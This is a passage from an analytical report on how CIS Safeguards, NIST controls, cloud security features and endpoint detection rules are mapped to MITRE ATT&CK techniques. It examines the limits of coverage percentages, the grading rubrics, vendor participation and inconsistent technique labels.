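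CIS used ATT&CK's mitigations to link Safeguards to techniques, as MITRE's mappers later did. In version 1.0, it matched Safeguards to mitigations, and so to the techniques MITRE lists under each mitigation. This can link a Safeguard to techniques it does not defend against, because one mitigation often contains different advice for different techniques. For example, ATT&CK lists User Training as a mitigation for both phishing and passwords left in files, but its advice on passwords is to make developers and administrators aware of the risk. A Safeguard that trains staff to recognise phishing does not address that risk.

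For version 2.0, CIS kept a technique under a mitigation only if a Safeguard could itself mitigate or detect that technique. It also began mapping to sub-techniques, which didn't exist in ATT&CK 6.3, the release used for version 1.0.

The last step was to count, and a guest article for Tripwire explains two terms that CIS uses for this. A Safeguard's *security function* is its ability to defend against techniques, regardless of the attack. Its *security value* is its benefit against a particular attack type or group of types. For a whole set of Safeguards, such as IG1, CIS reports coverage under another name, as the share of techniques that the set defends against.

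### The figures in versions 1.0 and 2.0

The table combines the results CIS (2021) announced for version 2.0 with those it announced earlier for version 1.0. Version 2.0 maps version 8 of the Controls to ATT&CK 8.2. Blank cells are combinations missing from the announcements.

| Techniques counted | Safeguards in place | Version 1.0 (2020) | Version 2.0 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ATT&CK | IG1 | about 62% | 74% |
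| All of ATT&CK | All | about 83% | 86% |
| Five attack types together | IG1 | | 77% |
| Five attack types together | All | | 91% |
| Malware | IG1 | 79% | 77% |
| Ransomware | IG1 | | 78% |
| Ransomware | All | 90% | 92% |
| Web application hacking | IG1 | | 86% |
| Web application hacking | All | 100% | |
| Insider and privilege misuse | IG1 | 100% | 86% |
| Targeted intrusions | IG1 | | 83% |
| Targeted intrusions | All | 80% | |

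In version 2.0, IG1 contains 37% of the Safeguards and covers 74% of ATT&CK. The other 97 Safeguards add only 12 percentage points. This gives some support to CIS's argument for starting with IG1, but it understates the value of IG2 and IG3, because a second Safeguard against the same technique doesn't raise coverage. For instance, IG1 requires anti-malware software, and IG2 adds software that recognises malware by its behaviour, which can catch previously unseen malware. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to choosing Safeguards from IG2 and IG3, which was one of the two uses Dukes had in mind.

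CIS designed IG1 against general, untargeted attacks, yet IG1 covers 83% of the techniques in targeted intrusions and only 77% of those in malware attacks. This is probably because a technique counts the same whoever uses it, not because basic precautions work better against a determined intruder than against common malware. For example, a criminal gang and a state intelligence service may both try common passwords on many accounts. ATT&CK records this as Password Spraying however patient or well funded the attacker is.

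The largest change between the two versions is in insider misuse, where IG1's coverage fell from 100% to 86%. Counting sub-techniques can lower coverage as well as raise it. For example, an attack pattern might have five techniques, each with a mapped Safeguard, where account lockout is the only Safeguard mapped to Brute Force. Replacing Brute Force with its four sub-techniques would leave Password Cracking uncovered, so coverage would fall from 100% to seven out of eight, or 88%.

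Sub-techniques may not explain the whole fall, because CIS changed several other things at the same time. It used newer versions of the Controls and ATT&CK, drew on newer threat reports, and applied the stricter rule on mitigations. IG1 also grew from 43 Safeguards in version 1.0 (CIS, 2020) to 56, which probably accounts for part of the rise in its coverage of ATT&CK from 62% to 74%. The two percentages are hard to compare because Dukes describes the 62% as focused on five tactics, from Initial Access to Defense Evasion.

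The table allows only a partial comparison for targeted intrusions. All the Safeguards together covered 80% in version 1.0. In version 2.0, IG1 alone covers 83%, so the full set must cover at least that much. Coverage of targeted intrusions therefore rose, while coverage of insider misuse fell.

Dukes said in the 2021 announcement that the new results "increased our confidence that our conclusions from the first CDM were correct". The broad conclusion held, since IG1 still covers most of the techniques in every attack type. The individual percentages are less reliable. One changed by 14 points in 14 months, so a difference of a few points between two attack types means very little.

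### What "defends against 86%" means

The 86% is a share of the techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK 8.2, and each one counts if at least one Safeguard maps to it. Dukes told Tripwire that the test was whether a Safeguard has "any value" against a step in an important attack, and he called the work as a whole "not perfect". CIS is similarly cautious about its Benchmarks, which are guides to configuring particular products securely. CIS's *Cyber-Attack Defense* says that a Benchmark recommendation that maps to a technique "potentially mitigates, or disrupts" it.

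Under the version 2.0 rule, a Safeguard "defends" against a technique even if it only detects it. The headline percentages don't separate prevention from detection, so they can't establish whether prevention works. In the interview, however, Dukes called the Safeguards "preventative measures", and his interviewer, Tim Erlin, took the results as strong evidence that prevention is not a lost cause.

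How much protection 86% coverage provides depends on how often the Safeguards work. Suppose an attack has five steps, each a technique drawn at random from ATT&CK, and the attacker gets one try at each. If a mapped Safeguard stops a technique with probability *e*, and the steps are independent, then:

chance that the attack succeeds = (1 − 0.86 × *e*)⁵

If Safeguards stop half of all attempts (*e* = 0.5), the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If they stop one attempt in ten (*e* = 0.1), it succeeds about 64% of the time. Coverage is 86% in both cases. Real attackers would succeed more often, because they can retry and can choose techniques from the 14% that no Safeguard covers.

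Some of that 14% is outside CIS's control, because ATT&CK lists no mitigation for certain techniques. According to the guest article for Tripwire, CIS lists these techniques in appendices to its guide, separately from those that have a mitigation but no matching Safeguard.

Others have repeated the percentages less carefully. The same guest article calls IG1's coverage of each attack type a "protection level". Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, which presents the model from CIS's point of view, opens by claiming that CIS's guidance can help organisations defend against up to 92% of attacker techniques. That figure applies only to ransomware and only with all 153 Safeguards in place, and the article later gives it as 91%.

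### Secure configuration and asset inventories

CIS found that Safeguard 4.1, Establish and Maintain a Secure Configuration Process, was the most effective against the five attack types. Dukes attributes this to the many attacks that exploit poor configuration, such as users with access they don't need or network ports left open for no reason. That is plausible, but the Safeguard's breadth also raises its ranking, as CM-6's does in the MITRE mapping.

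The result is also hard to act on. Safeguard 4.1 requires a process, but an organisation can have a process that produces weak settings. The protection comes from the settings themselves, and a single operating system can have hundreds of them. CIS refers readers to its Benchmarks for these.

Asset inventories have the opposite problem. The Help Net Security article acknowledges that some IG1 Safeguards, such as tracking hardware and software, may not appear in ATT&CK as defences, although other Safeguards depend on them. ATT&CK has mitigations for configuring and updating software, but none for keeping an inventory. A list of servers doesn't stop an attack, but an organisation that has forgotten about a server will not patch it, and patching does map to techniques.

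Ranking Safeguards by how many techniques they map to would therefore put inventories near the bottom, although they have to be implemented early. NIST's guide to mappings calls this relationship *precedes*, but the label would apply between two Safeguards, and a mapping to ATT&CK only pairs Safeguards with techniques. CIS put inventories in IG1 on the judgement of its experts. Dukes told Tripwire that inventories and data protection are the foundation for everything else in security, and that many organisations find inventories difficult to create and maintain.

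One way to handle the problem is to keep such Safeguards out of the ranking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Blueprint for Ransomware Defense Mapped to NIST CSF 2.0* (2025), a selection of CIS Safeguards against ransomware, labels each one "Foundational" or "Actionable". The Foundational ones include the asset inventory (1.1), the processes for managing vulnerabilities and audit logs, and Safeguard 4.2, the equivalent of 4.1 for network equipment. Safeguards 4.1 and 1.1 are thus similar kinds of groundwork, and 4.1 probably ranks so much higher in CIS's model because ATT&CK happens to list mitigations about configuration.

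Recent incident data also suggest that inventories matter more than their technique counts indicate. According to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, exploiting software vulnerabilities is now the most common way for attackers to get in. To counter this, Verizon's report recommends the CIS Controls on software inventories and vulnerability management. The recommendation isn't fully independent of CIS, because Philippe Langlois, an author of Verizon's report, used to work there. But the reasoning holds regardless, since an organisation can only patch software it knows it has.

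### Updates since 2021

CIS kept version 2.0 of the model for five years. During that time it released version 8.1 of the Controls, which according to CIS still has 153 Safeguards. ATT&CK changed far more, going from version 8.2 to version 19.

People kept using the old mapping because it was available. One Tripwire author linked CIS Benchmarks to ATT&CK in two steps, from Benchmark to Safeguard and from Safeguard to technique. The author acknowledged that ATT&CK 8.2 was an old version but said it provided a dataset to work with. Joining two mappings this way also overstates what each setting does. A single Windows setting that maps to Safeguard 4.1 is counted as countering every technique on the Safeguard's list, although it may hinder only one of them.

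CIS launched an updated model on 21 September 2026, according to its *Press Release* page. CIS had previewed this version, 3.0, in a June webinar, *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), promising updated frameworks, better coverage, and tools such as "Attack Cards" for applying the results. The main addition is an "Active Defense Lifecycle", which shows when in an attack a Safeguard stops the attacker. CIS already had this goal in 2020, when Dukes wrote that it wanted to determine each Safeguard's role at each stage of an attack.

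The headline percentages leave out when each Safeguard acts, which is useful to know. A Safeguard that keeps an attacker out of the network counts the same as one that helps only after the attacker has found the data. Timing doesn't show how often a Safeguard works, though, and the preview doesn't mention any measure of that. Version 3.0 also can't include the techniques MITRE added in ATT&CK 20, which came out three weeks later.

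## Mappings of cloud platforms and vendor security products

NIST controls and CIS Safeguards describe what an organisation should achieve, but not which products to use. A company that runs its systems on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud will meet many controls with security features that the provider sells. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has therefore mapped these features directly to ATT&CK. Each pairing of a feature with a technique has a grade for how well the feature counters the technique, and usually a written reason, whereas the MITRE mapping includes neither grades nor reasons.

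### The five platforms and who took part

The Center has mapped three cloud platforms, Microsoft's office software and a line of Intel processors.

| Platform | First version | ATT&CK version at the time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | June 2021 | 8.2 | Over 45 features |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | September 2021 | 9 | 20 services with 487 pairs, after an update in 2024 |
| Google Cloud | June 2022 | 10 | 49 features |
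| Microsoft 365 | December 2023 | 14.1 | 470 pairs for the Defender products alone, after an update in 2025 |
| Intel vPro | August 2024 | 15.1 | Over 230 pairs |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since updated the AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft 365 mappings to ATT&CK 16.1, the same version as the newest MITRE mapping. The dates and counts for Microsoft 365 come from the Center's *M365* page.

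Vendors helped map their own products in most of these projects. For Azure, MITRE's *Center for Threat-Informed Defense Releases New Control Mappings* lists Microsoft among eight participants. The others were AttackIQ, Ernst & Young, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase, US Bank, Verizon and a company that MITRE didn't name. According to Microsoft's *MITRE ATT&CK® mappings released for built-in Azure security controls* (2021), the Center compiled the list of features with input from Microsoft and other members, and took part of it from a security benchmark Microsoft had published. Ninichuck and Ghanizada (2022) report in *Announcing MITRE ATT&CK mappings for Google Cloud security capabilities* that Google was the Center's research partner for its own platform.

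Vendors were most involved in the Intel project. Bergeron (2025), in *Stacked Defense from the Hardware Up*, names AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Intel and Microsoft as participants. The mapping covers Intel hardware features as used by Microsoft's Windows 11 and Defender and by CrowdStrike's Falcon, so three of the four participants sold the products under assessment. CrowdStrike describes itself and Intel as key sponsors of the research.

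AWS is the exception, since Amazon isn't among the seven members Bergeron lists as behind the Center's programme of regular updates, which began with AWS in November 2024. The seven are the Center for Internet Security, Citigroup, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase, Lloyds Banking Group, Verizon and Amazon's competitor Microsoft. The programme was also due to update the Microsoft 365 mapping, where Microsoft was again assessing its own products.

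The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2021 Impact Report* (2021) promises "independent data" on which Azure and AWS features are most useful. The word "independent" is easier to accept for AWS than for Azure, and it would be hard to accept for Intel vPro. Vendors know their products best and can correct mistakes, and the banks and hospital companies in these projects are customers with no reason to want inflated grades. But the published pairs include only the grade and the reason for it, not who argued for them, so readers can't check whether a vendor's involvement affected the grades.

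### How the Center grades a feature

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* has five steps. Mappers list the platform's security features, read the documentation for each one, find the techniques and sub-techniques it could counter, grade each pairing of feature and technique, and record the result. They therefore start from the vendor's documentation, whereas the mappers of SP 800-53 started from ATT&CK's mitigations.

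The grades come from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric*. A mapper decides whether the feature protects against the technique, detects it or responds to it, and then grades that function as minimal, partial or significant. Protecting includes both preventing a technique and limiting its damage. Responding means acting after the technique has succeeded.

| Function | Minimal | Partial | Significant |
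|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Addresses little of the technique | Addresses a medium to large part of it, but acts only every few hours or days | Addresses a large part of it, and acts at once or within minutes |
| Detect | Addresses little of the technique, or an uncertain part | Addresses a medium to large part of it, but is slow, or has unknown or mediocre accuracy | Addresses a large part of it at once or within minutes, with few false alarms and few misses |
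| Respond | Gives an analyst information, such as an ATT&CK label on an event | Contains the incident, for example by quarantining a file or disabling an account | Removes the threat, for example by deleting malware or forcing a password change |

Three factors determine the grades for protection and detection. The most important is how much of the technique the feature addresses, including the real cases that ATT&CK lists as procedures. The rubric calls this "coverage", but it does not mean the share of techniques with a mapped control. If coverage is low, the grade is normally minimal, however fast or accurate the feature is. The other factors are timing (whether the feature works continuously, at intervals or only after some trigger) and, for detection, accuracy.

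The rubric doesn't cover every case. For example, a feature that protects against a medium part of a technique in real time is too narrow for "significant" but too fast to fit the description of "partial". A mapper would presumably use their judgement and choose "partial". The Center presents its list of factors as illustrative, so two careful mappers could follow the rubric and still reach different grades.

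A technique's grade also reflects the grades of its sub-techniques. If a feature gives significant protection against most of them, the technique should be graded "significant". If it does so for only a minority, the mapper has to lower the technique's grade but can decide by how much. Sub-techniques for operating systems that the platform barely supports don't count, so an Azure feature isn't graded lower for not covering attacks specific to Apple computers.

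The effect can be large. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *M365 Microsoft 365 Defender Capability Group* gives Microsoft Defender for Identity only a minimal grade for detecting OS Credential Dumping, the theft of passwords and hashes from a computer's memory or files. According to the note, the product has partial or significant grades for a few sub-techniques and detects none of the rest. A buyer worried about one sub-technique would need to look up that sub-technique's grade.

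The rubric also discourages minimal grades for sub-techniques. If a feature could technically hinder a sub-technique but nobody would use it for that purpose, the Center recommends leaving the pair out. NIST's guide to mappings likewise recommends leaving out tenuous relationships. Such a rule would probably have removed many of the MITRE mapping's pairs for broad controls such as CM-6.

### Two Amazon services against Brute Force

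Amazon Cognito manages logins for the apps that companies build on AWS, and it can require multi-factor authentication. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense grades it "protect, significant" against Brute Force. Multi-factor authentication counts as protection because a correct password is no longer enough to log in. Its breadth is high because all four sub-techniques are ways of obtaining a working password, and its timing is immediate because it acts at every login. Accuracy doesn't affect the grade because it is a factor only for detection. Each of the four sub-techniques gets "significant", so Brute Force as a whole does too.

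Cognito can't prevent one of the four, Password Cracking, which happens offline. The Center notes that multi-factor authentication reduces "the impact of a password compromise", which counts as protection under the rubric. A reader may find a score of "significant" generous for a feature that doesn't stop the cracking itself, but can see the reasoning behind it.

Amazon GuardDuty, which watches AWS accounts and machines for suspicious activity, is graded "detect, minimal" against Brute Force. It can detect password guessing only over a few remote login protocols, such as SSH and Windows Remote Desktop, and this low breadth alone is enough for a minimal grade. The MITRE mapping links SI-4 to Password Cracking, but GuardDuty is not mapped to that technique because it couldn't observe it.

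The table shows the two graded pairs next to the NIST pairs that a buyer might consult for the same purpose. The NIST pairs come from MITRE's mapping for ATT&CK 9.

| Paired with Brute Force | Relationship | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IA-2 Identification and Authentication | Protects | None | None |
| NIST SI-4 System Monitoring | Protects | None | None |
| Amazon Cognito | Protect | Significant | A password alone no longer gives access |
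| Amazon GuardDuty | Detect | Minimal | Covers only some login protocols |

The graded pairs show that a company with only GuardDuty has almost no defence against Brute Force and that multi-factor authentication should come first. From the NIST pairs, a buyer would conclude that authentication and monitoring are equally good answers to it. Counting covered techniques doesn't reveal the difference, since either GuardDuty or Cognito alone makes Brute Force a covered technique. Ranking services by number of pairs doesn't either, because it puts GuardDuty, with 69, above Cognito, with 7, even though five of Cognito's pairs are graded "protect, significant".

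The reasons for low grades are just as useful. GuardDuty has a minimal grade for detecting Scheduled Transfer, the technique of timing data theft to blend in with normal traffic. According to the note, accuracy and breadth are unknown because the relevant alert only flags traffic volumes that differ from a baseline. A company worried about slow theft of large files can see from this that it needs better detection.

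But a grade describes what a feature can do, which may be more than it does for a particular customer. Cognito doesn't protect anyone who leaves multi-factor authentication off, or accounts that log in by another route. The grades also only rank features. Two "partial" features don't add up to a "significant" one, and nobody has estimated the probability that a "significant" feature stops an attack, which the calculation about CIS's 86% needed.

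### Grades that rest on documentation

The mappers worked from documents, so thin documentation can lower a grade. Amazon Cognito can block accounts whose passwords have leaked elsewhere and can challenge unusual logins. The Center graded it "partial" against Cloud Accounts, the sub-technique of logging in to a cloud service with real credentials. It explained that it had too little detail on how these functions work, so it chose a conservative grade. The grade might rise if Amazon published more, even if the product didn't change.

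Elsewhere, the mappers had to infer what a product could do from unclear documentation. They graded Defender for Identity as minimal for detecting theft of the file that stores a Windows network's password hashes. Their note says that the documentation for one alert "implies that it may be able to detect" the transfer of such files, which a laboratory test could have confirmed or ruled out.

Some grades are difficult to reconcile with the rubric:

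- The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *M365 Microsoft Purview Capability Group* grades Microsoft's audit log "protect, partial" against Electron Applications, a sub-technique in which attackers run their code through trusted programs. The note describes recording events and searching them later. That sounds like detection, or like help for an analyst, which the rubric would grade "respond, minimal".
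- GuardDuty has a minimal grade for detecting Internal Proxy, in which attackers relay traffic between machines inside a network. The alert behind the grade looks for Tor, a public anonymity network outside it. The mappers seem to have copied the note from the parent technique.
- GuardDuty's grades for Password Guessing, Password Spraying and Credential Stuffing are all minimal, although the rubric advises against minimal grades at that level.

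Readers could find these errors only because the reasons for the mappings were written down, though the examples don't show how common such errors are. When MITRE released the Azure mapping, it called this kind of work "labor intensive" and "often subjective". Bergeron also expected people to disagree with the Intel project's approach, and possibly with individual pairs.

### The Cloud Controls Matrix

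In January 2026 the Center returned to ungraded pairs when it mapped version 4.1 of the Cloud Controls Matrix to ATT&CK 17.1. The matrix, published by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, is a catalog of controls for cloud providers and their customers. It resembles SP 800-53 more than it resembles a list of Amazon's products. Bergeron and Bah (2026) describe the mapping in *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK*. They found more than 200 controls in scope, across 17 subject areas, and made more than 900 pairs. The Cloud Security Alliance, Citigroup, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and JPMorgan Chase took part.

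That is roughly four or five pairs per control, compared with an average of 47 in the MITRE mapping for ATT&CK 14.1. Controls in the matrix may be narrower, or the mappers may have been stricter, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which. The method resembles the one for SP 800-53 and has no grading step, but the mappers wrote down a rationale for each pair.

Bergeron and Bah use the example of control AIS-05, Automated Application Security Testing, which requires providers and customers to have a strategy for testing their applications. The matrix's guidance recommends scanning code for passwords and keys that developers left in it, scanning third-party libraries for vulnerabilities, and testing for attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. According to Bergeron and Bah, following the guidance can mitigate up to 20 techniques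 and sub-techniques.

Two of these show how much the pairs vary. In the sub-technique Cloud API, attackers, often using stolen credentials, run commands through the interface that administrators use to control a cloud service. A scan that finds a key in published code removes one source of such credentials if somebody then replaces the key. In Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools, attackers tamper with software components before the victim installs them. A vulnerability scanner recognises components with known flaws, so it would probably miss recently planted malicious code.

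The platform rubric would show some of this. Automated tests run at intervals or when developers change the code, so on timing alone they would usually score no higher than "partial". Against tampered components, they might well score "minimal". The actual mapping lists AIS-05 as mitigating both sub-techniques, and a user has to read the rationale to learn more.

The mapping is more useful for looking up a known attack tool than for counting pairs. Bergeron and Bah suggest Pacu, a free program that both security testers and attackers use to exploit badly configured AWS accounts. It can steal passwords from a cloud service's secrets store and add credentials to an account the attacker already controls. A defender can look up both sub-techniques, see which controls apply and read why. MITRE makes the stronger claim that the mapping supports "targeted investments". The mapping can help an organisation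 find relevant controls, but without grades it offers little help in choosing between two.

### From "mapped" to "validated"

Vendors can use such mappings in advertising, and the Intel project shows how claims about them can become exaggerated. Bergeron reports that one combination of features, Intel's threat detection hardware with CrowdStrike's memory scanning, has protect or detect pairs with over 90 techniques and sub-techniques. CrowdStrike's announcement says that 93 "were mapped". A sales brief from the computer maker Dell says that Intel and CrowdStrike have "validated" over 93. But the Center's method is to read public documentation and grade what it describes, and none of its five steps involves running an attack against the product.

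Claims of this kind are common. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) found 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing. Twelve of them advertised their performance in ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's public tests of security products. Of the work covered here, this USENIX Security paper examines the basis for such claims in the most detail, using data from October 2022.

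Virkud and colleagues examined products that monitor computers for signs of attack. Each product contains hundreds of rules describing suspicious activity, and the vendor labels most rules with one or more ATT&CK techniques. For example, Carbon Black applies the label Indicator Removal to a rule that detects a particular Windows program clearing the system's logs.

The researchers collected the labelled rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and of Sigma, a public collection that anyone can contribute to. They counted how many of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK 11 had at least one rule. They ignored sub-techniques because vendors rarely used them as labels.

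| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 | 2,195 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 | 100 | 92 | 151 |
| Coverage | 55% | 52% | 48% | 79% |
| Coverage by high-risk rules only | | 25% | 26% | |

The last row counts only rules that the vendor gave a high or critical risk score. Analysts tend to look at these first and may never get to the rest. Counting only these rules cuts coverage by about half for Splunk and Elastic. Carbon Black had no risk scores but scored rules by severity, meaning the damage an attack could do. Counting only its high-severity rules reduces coverage much less, from 55% to 46%. The drop therefore depends on the product and the type of score, and the study's headline figure of 25% to 26% doesn't apply to all three products.

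A technique with one rule also counts as much as a technique with many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for attacks that run through trusted Windows programs, while about a tenth of the techniques in each product had a single rule.

None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, so a company that bought all three would have covered 72% of the techniques. Three of the researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of the missing techniques to find out why. For 21 of them, the available detection methods work badly, often because they would produce too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers these products monitor, and 8 take place on other people's systems, as when an attacker studies a company's staff on social media. A vendor could add rules for some of these techniques to raise its percentage, but the extra alarms might make the product worse.

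### Disagreement over labels

Coverage figures are comparable only if vendors label the same behaviour in the same way. Virkud and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing the labels on rules that named the same threat, such as a piece of malware, a software vulnerability or a hacking group. They found 37 threats that were named in the rules of at least two commercial products.

For 19 of the 37, no two products shared any technique. The products agreed completely on one. Of 296 technique labels, they agreed on 37, or 12.5%. For FIN7, a criminal group, the three products used a total of 14 techniques with no overlap.

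These numbers exaggerate the disagreement about labelling. A group like FIN7 does many things, and, as the paper acknowledges, two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its behaviour, in which case different labels are correct. Rules that detect nearly the same event are better evidence. Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses, and the two rules differed by one command option. Elastic labelled its rule Application Layer Protocol, under the tactic Command and Control, while Splunk labelled its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would suspect that an intruder was sending instructions to the machine, and an analyst using Splunk would suspect that data was leaving it.

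Both labels are defensible, since the command could serve either purpose. Vendors also chose different but defensible labels for a Linux vulnerability that lets ordinary users gain full control of a machine. Carbon Black labeled it Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, while Splunk and Elastic chose Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. ATT&CK's descriptions of the two are hard to tell apart. Carbon Black even gave different sets of labels to its own overlapping rules for the same malware.

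The coverage figures are out of date, because vendors have had four years to change their rules and ATT&CK has grown from 191 techniques to 227. The disagreement over labels probably persists, because it comes from overlapping techniques and from commands that can serve several purposes, and vendors cannot fix either problem by writing more rules.

More recent work at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense addresses part of this problem. It covers "ambiguous" techniques, where the usual records can't show whether an action is malicious. The Center scores each source of log data on six properties, including how much noise it generates, how easily an attacker can evade detection and how many ways of carrying out the technique it reveals. Defenders can use the scores to choose the logs most likely to support a good detection, which a technique label alone wouldn't identify. Unlike the 2022 comparison,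 this work rates data sources rather than vendors' rules.

### What vendors and MITRE replied

Virkud and colleagues shared their findings with the vendors before publication, and one vendor discussed the results with them. Its staff already knew that high coverage and good monitoring can conflict, and its marketing team welcomed an argument against giving coverage so much weight in product rankings. Google, which also sells security software, makes a similar point in its promotional material: "Checking the boxes for coverage is not enough."

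MITRE's staff replied that they already advise users in their guidelines not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist, and that buyers should study in detail what a product detects. One of them argued that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and that the variety could be useful. On this view, ATT&CK is a shared vocabulary for describing attacks, and a label does not guarantee that a rule is good. Bergeron and Bah likewise recommend the Cloud Controls Matrix mapping partly as a common language for people who study threats, build defences, test them and manage risk.

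The reply holds for an experienced analyst who can read the rule behind the label while investigating an alert, as Virkud and colleagues accept. But buyers often see only the coverage percentage. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers chose products based on advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". If a label is only vocabulary, a percentage based on counting labels can't support that conclusion.

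The disagreement also matters to anyone who uses a mapping to choose controls. They usually start with a list of techniques from reports about a likely attacker, and someone had to choose those labels too. If a report labelled the nslookup command as Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, as Splunk did, the organisation would look up the controls for data theft. If the report used Elastic's label, the organisation would look up the controls for Application Layer Protocol instead.

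## A study that ranked NIST controls by the techniques they mitigate

Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, used the MITRE mapping to work out which NIST controls an organisation should adopt first if it has none. Their study is the fullest public attempt to choose controls from the mapping. They argue that no organisation can adopt hundreds of controls at once, and that earlier research on choosing controls considered budgets, assets and risk but gave little attention to the techniques attackers use.

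The study covers the 298 controls in SP 800-53, excluding enhancements, and the 188 techniques in ATT&CK 10, excluding sub-techniques. It also uses ATT&CK's records of the techniques used by 125 groups of people and 544 pieces of malware. It treats all 669 as attackers and counts each piece of malware as much as a group.

### How the study scores a control

Four of the study's seven measures contain its main ideas:

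technique coverage = number of techniques paired with the control

control redundancy = average number of other controls paired with each of those techniques

adversary technique coverage = average, over all attackers, of the share of an attacker's techniques that are paired with the control

mitigated risk = sum of (likelihood × severity) over the techniques paired with the control

Technique coverage here is a count for a single control, not a share of techniques, so "technique count" is a clearer name for it.

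The likelihood of a technique is the share of attackers who use it. Its severity depends on what attackers combine it with:

severity = *C* × e^(−*h*/8)

*C* is the number of tactics from which attackers draw other techniques to use with this one. *h* is the chance that an attacker who uses this technique does not combine it with a given one of those tactics, averaged over the tactics.

Rahman and Williams illustrate risk with a simplified record of two criminal groups. One uses Phishing, User Execution (tricking someone into opening a file) and Command and Scripting Interpreter (running commands or scripts). The other uses Command and Scripting Interpreter and two techniques for disguising files and bringing in tools. Scripting appears alongside four tactics, each in one of the two groups, so *h* is 0.5 and its severity is 3.76. Both groups use it, so its likelihood is 1 and its risk is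 3.76. Phishing appears alongside one tactic and in one group, so its severity is 1 and its risk is 0.5.

Suppose control A is paired with both of these techniques and control B with Phishing only:

| Measure | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| Technique count | 2 | 1 |
| Control redundancy | (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Adversary technique coverage | (2/3 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 50% | (1/3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 17% |
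| Mitigated risk | 3.76 + 0.5 = 4.26 | 0.5 |

Because *h* lies between 0 and 1, the exponential term can lower severity by at most 12%, so severity depends almost entirely on the number of tactics. Common techniques appear alongside nearly all tactics, so their severities differ little. The paper gives both the risk and the frequency of use for four Discovery techniques, and each risk is 93% to 95% of the frequency. (The published risks are on a smaller scale than those in the example.) For common techniques, "risk" in this study therefore mostly reflects how often attackers use them, and it doesn't account for the damage they do.

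### The ranking

The table shows the ten controls with the highest technique counts, with AC-7 (account lockout) added for comparison.

| Control | Technique count | Control redundancy | Adversary technique coverage | Mitigated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-4 System Monitoring | 120 | 14.3 | 71% | 8.03 |
| CM-6 Configuration Settings | 111 | 14.5 | 66% | 7.37 |
| CM-2 Baseline Configuration | 97 | 14.7 | 61% | 6.70 |
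| AC-3 Access Enforcement | 91 | 15.6 | 47% | 5.31 |
| CM-7 Least Functionality | 85 | 14.8 | 51% | 5.57 |
| CA-7 Continuous Monitoring | 84 | 15.7 | 57% | 6.32 |
| AC-6 Least Privilege | 83 | 16.0 | 42% | 4.88 |
| SI-3 Malicious Code Protection | 81 | 14.2 | 62% | 6.96 |
| SI-7 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | 70 | 16.8 | 41% | 4.51 |
| SC-7 Boundary Protection | 68 | 14.3 | 33% | 3.68 |
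| AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts | 6 | 21.3 | 2% | 0.29 |

The data on attackers change the order somewhat. SI-3, which includes anti-malware software, ranks eighth by technique count but third by adversary technique coverage and by risk, probably because four fifths of the attackers in the data are malware. But the same eight controls lead on every measure except redundancy. Rahman and Williams conclude that the technique count is the most important of their seven measures.

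Only 101 of the 298 controls are paired with any technique, and half of those have six or fewer pairs. The paper overstates the result when it says the other 197 "cannot mitigate any technique", because MITRE's scope rules excluded whole families, such as personnel security, from the mapping.

Of the 188 techniques, 53 have no mapped control. Discovery, the tactic of looking around a system after breaking in, accounts for 19 of them, more than any other tactic. Another 16 belong to Reconnaissance and Resource Development, where attackers mostly act outside the victim's network. The Discovery techniques matter more in practice because attackers use them often. System Information Discovery, for example, appears in the records of 42% of the attackers. On average, about a quarter of an attacker's techniques have no mapped control.

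Rahman and Williams call for new controls against Discovery techniques, but an existing control may be enough. SI-4 already requires organisations to monitor their systems, which can sometimes reveal an intruder who is looking around. ATT&CK lists few mitigations for Discovery techniques, which is probably why the mappers didn't pair SI-4 with them. Rahman and Williams' more immediate advice is to concentrate on detecting these techniques and to shut down the affected components when a suspicious process starts gathering system information.

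T1552 Unsecured Credentials, the theft of passwords and keys left in files and similar places, is at the other extreme, with 35 controls, including nine of the ten highest-ranked. The redundancy measure treats these 35 as alternatives, any of which could take over if another failed. But the paper suggests that an organisation may need several of them together. The mapping doesn't show which is true, because it doesn't record whether two controls replace or complement each other.

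This makes redundancy a risky basis for setting priorities. The study gives lower priority to 67 controls that mitigate few techniques and have many alternatives, and AC-7's scores put it in that group. Each technique AC-7 mitigates is listed with about 21 other controls. Those listed for Brute Force include AC-5 Separation of Duties, which can't replace a lockout.

### Twenty controls and the limit of coverage

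To turn the scores into a recommendation, Rahman and Williams put six of the measures on a common scale, reduced them to two dimensions by principal component analysis, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the 101 controls into groups with similar scores. The result was one group of 20 controls and another of 81. They call the 20 "critical" and urge organisations without controls to begin with them. In addition to the ten in the table above, the 20 are:

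- AC-2 Account Management, AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement and AC-5 Separation of Duties
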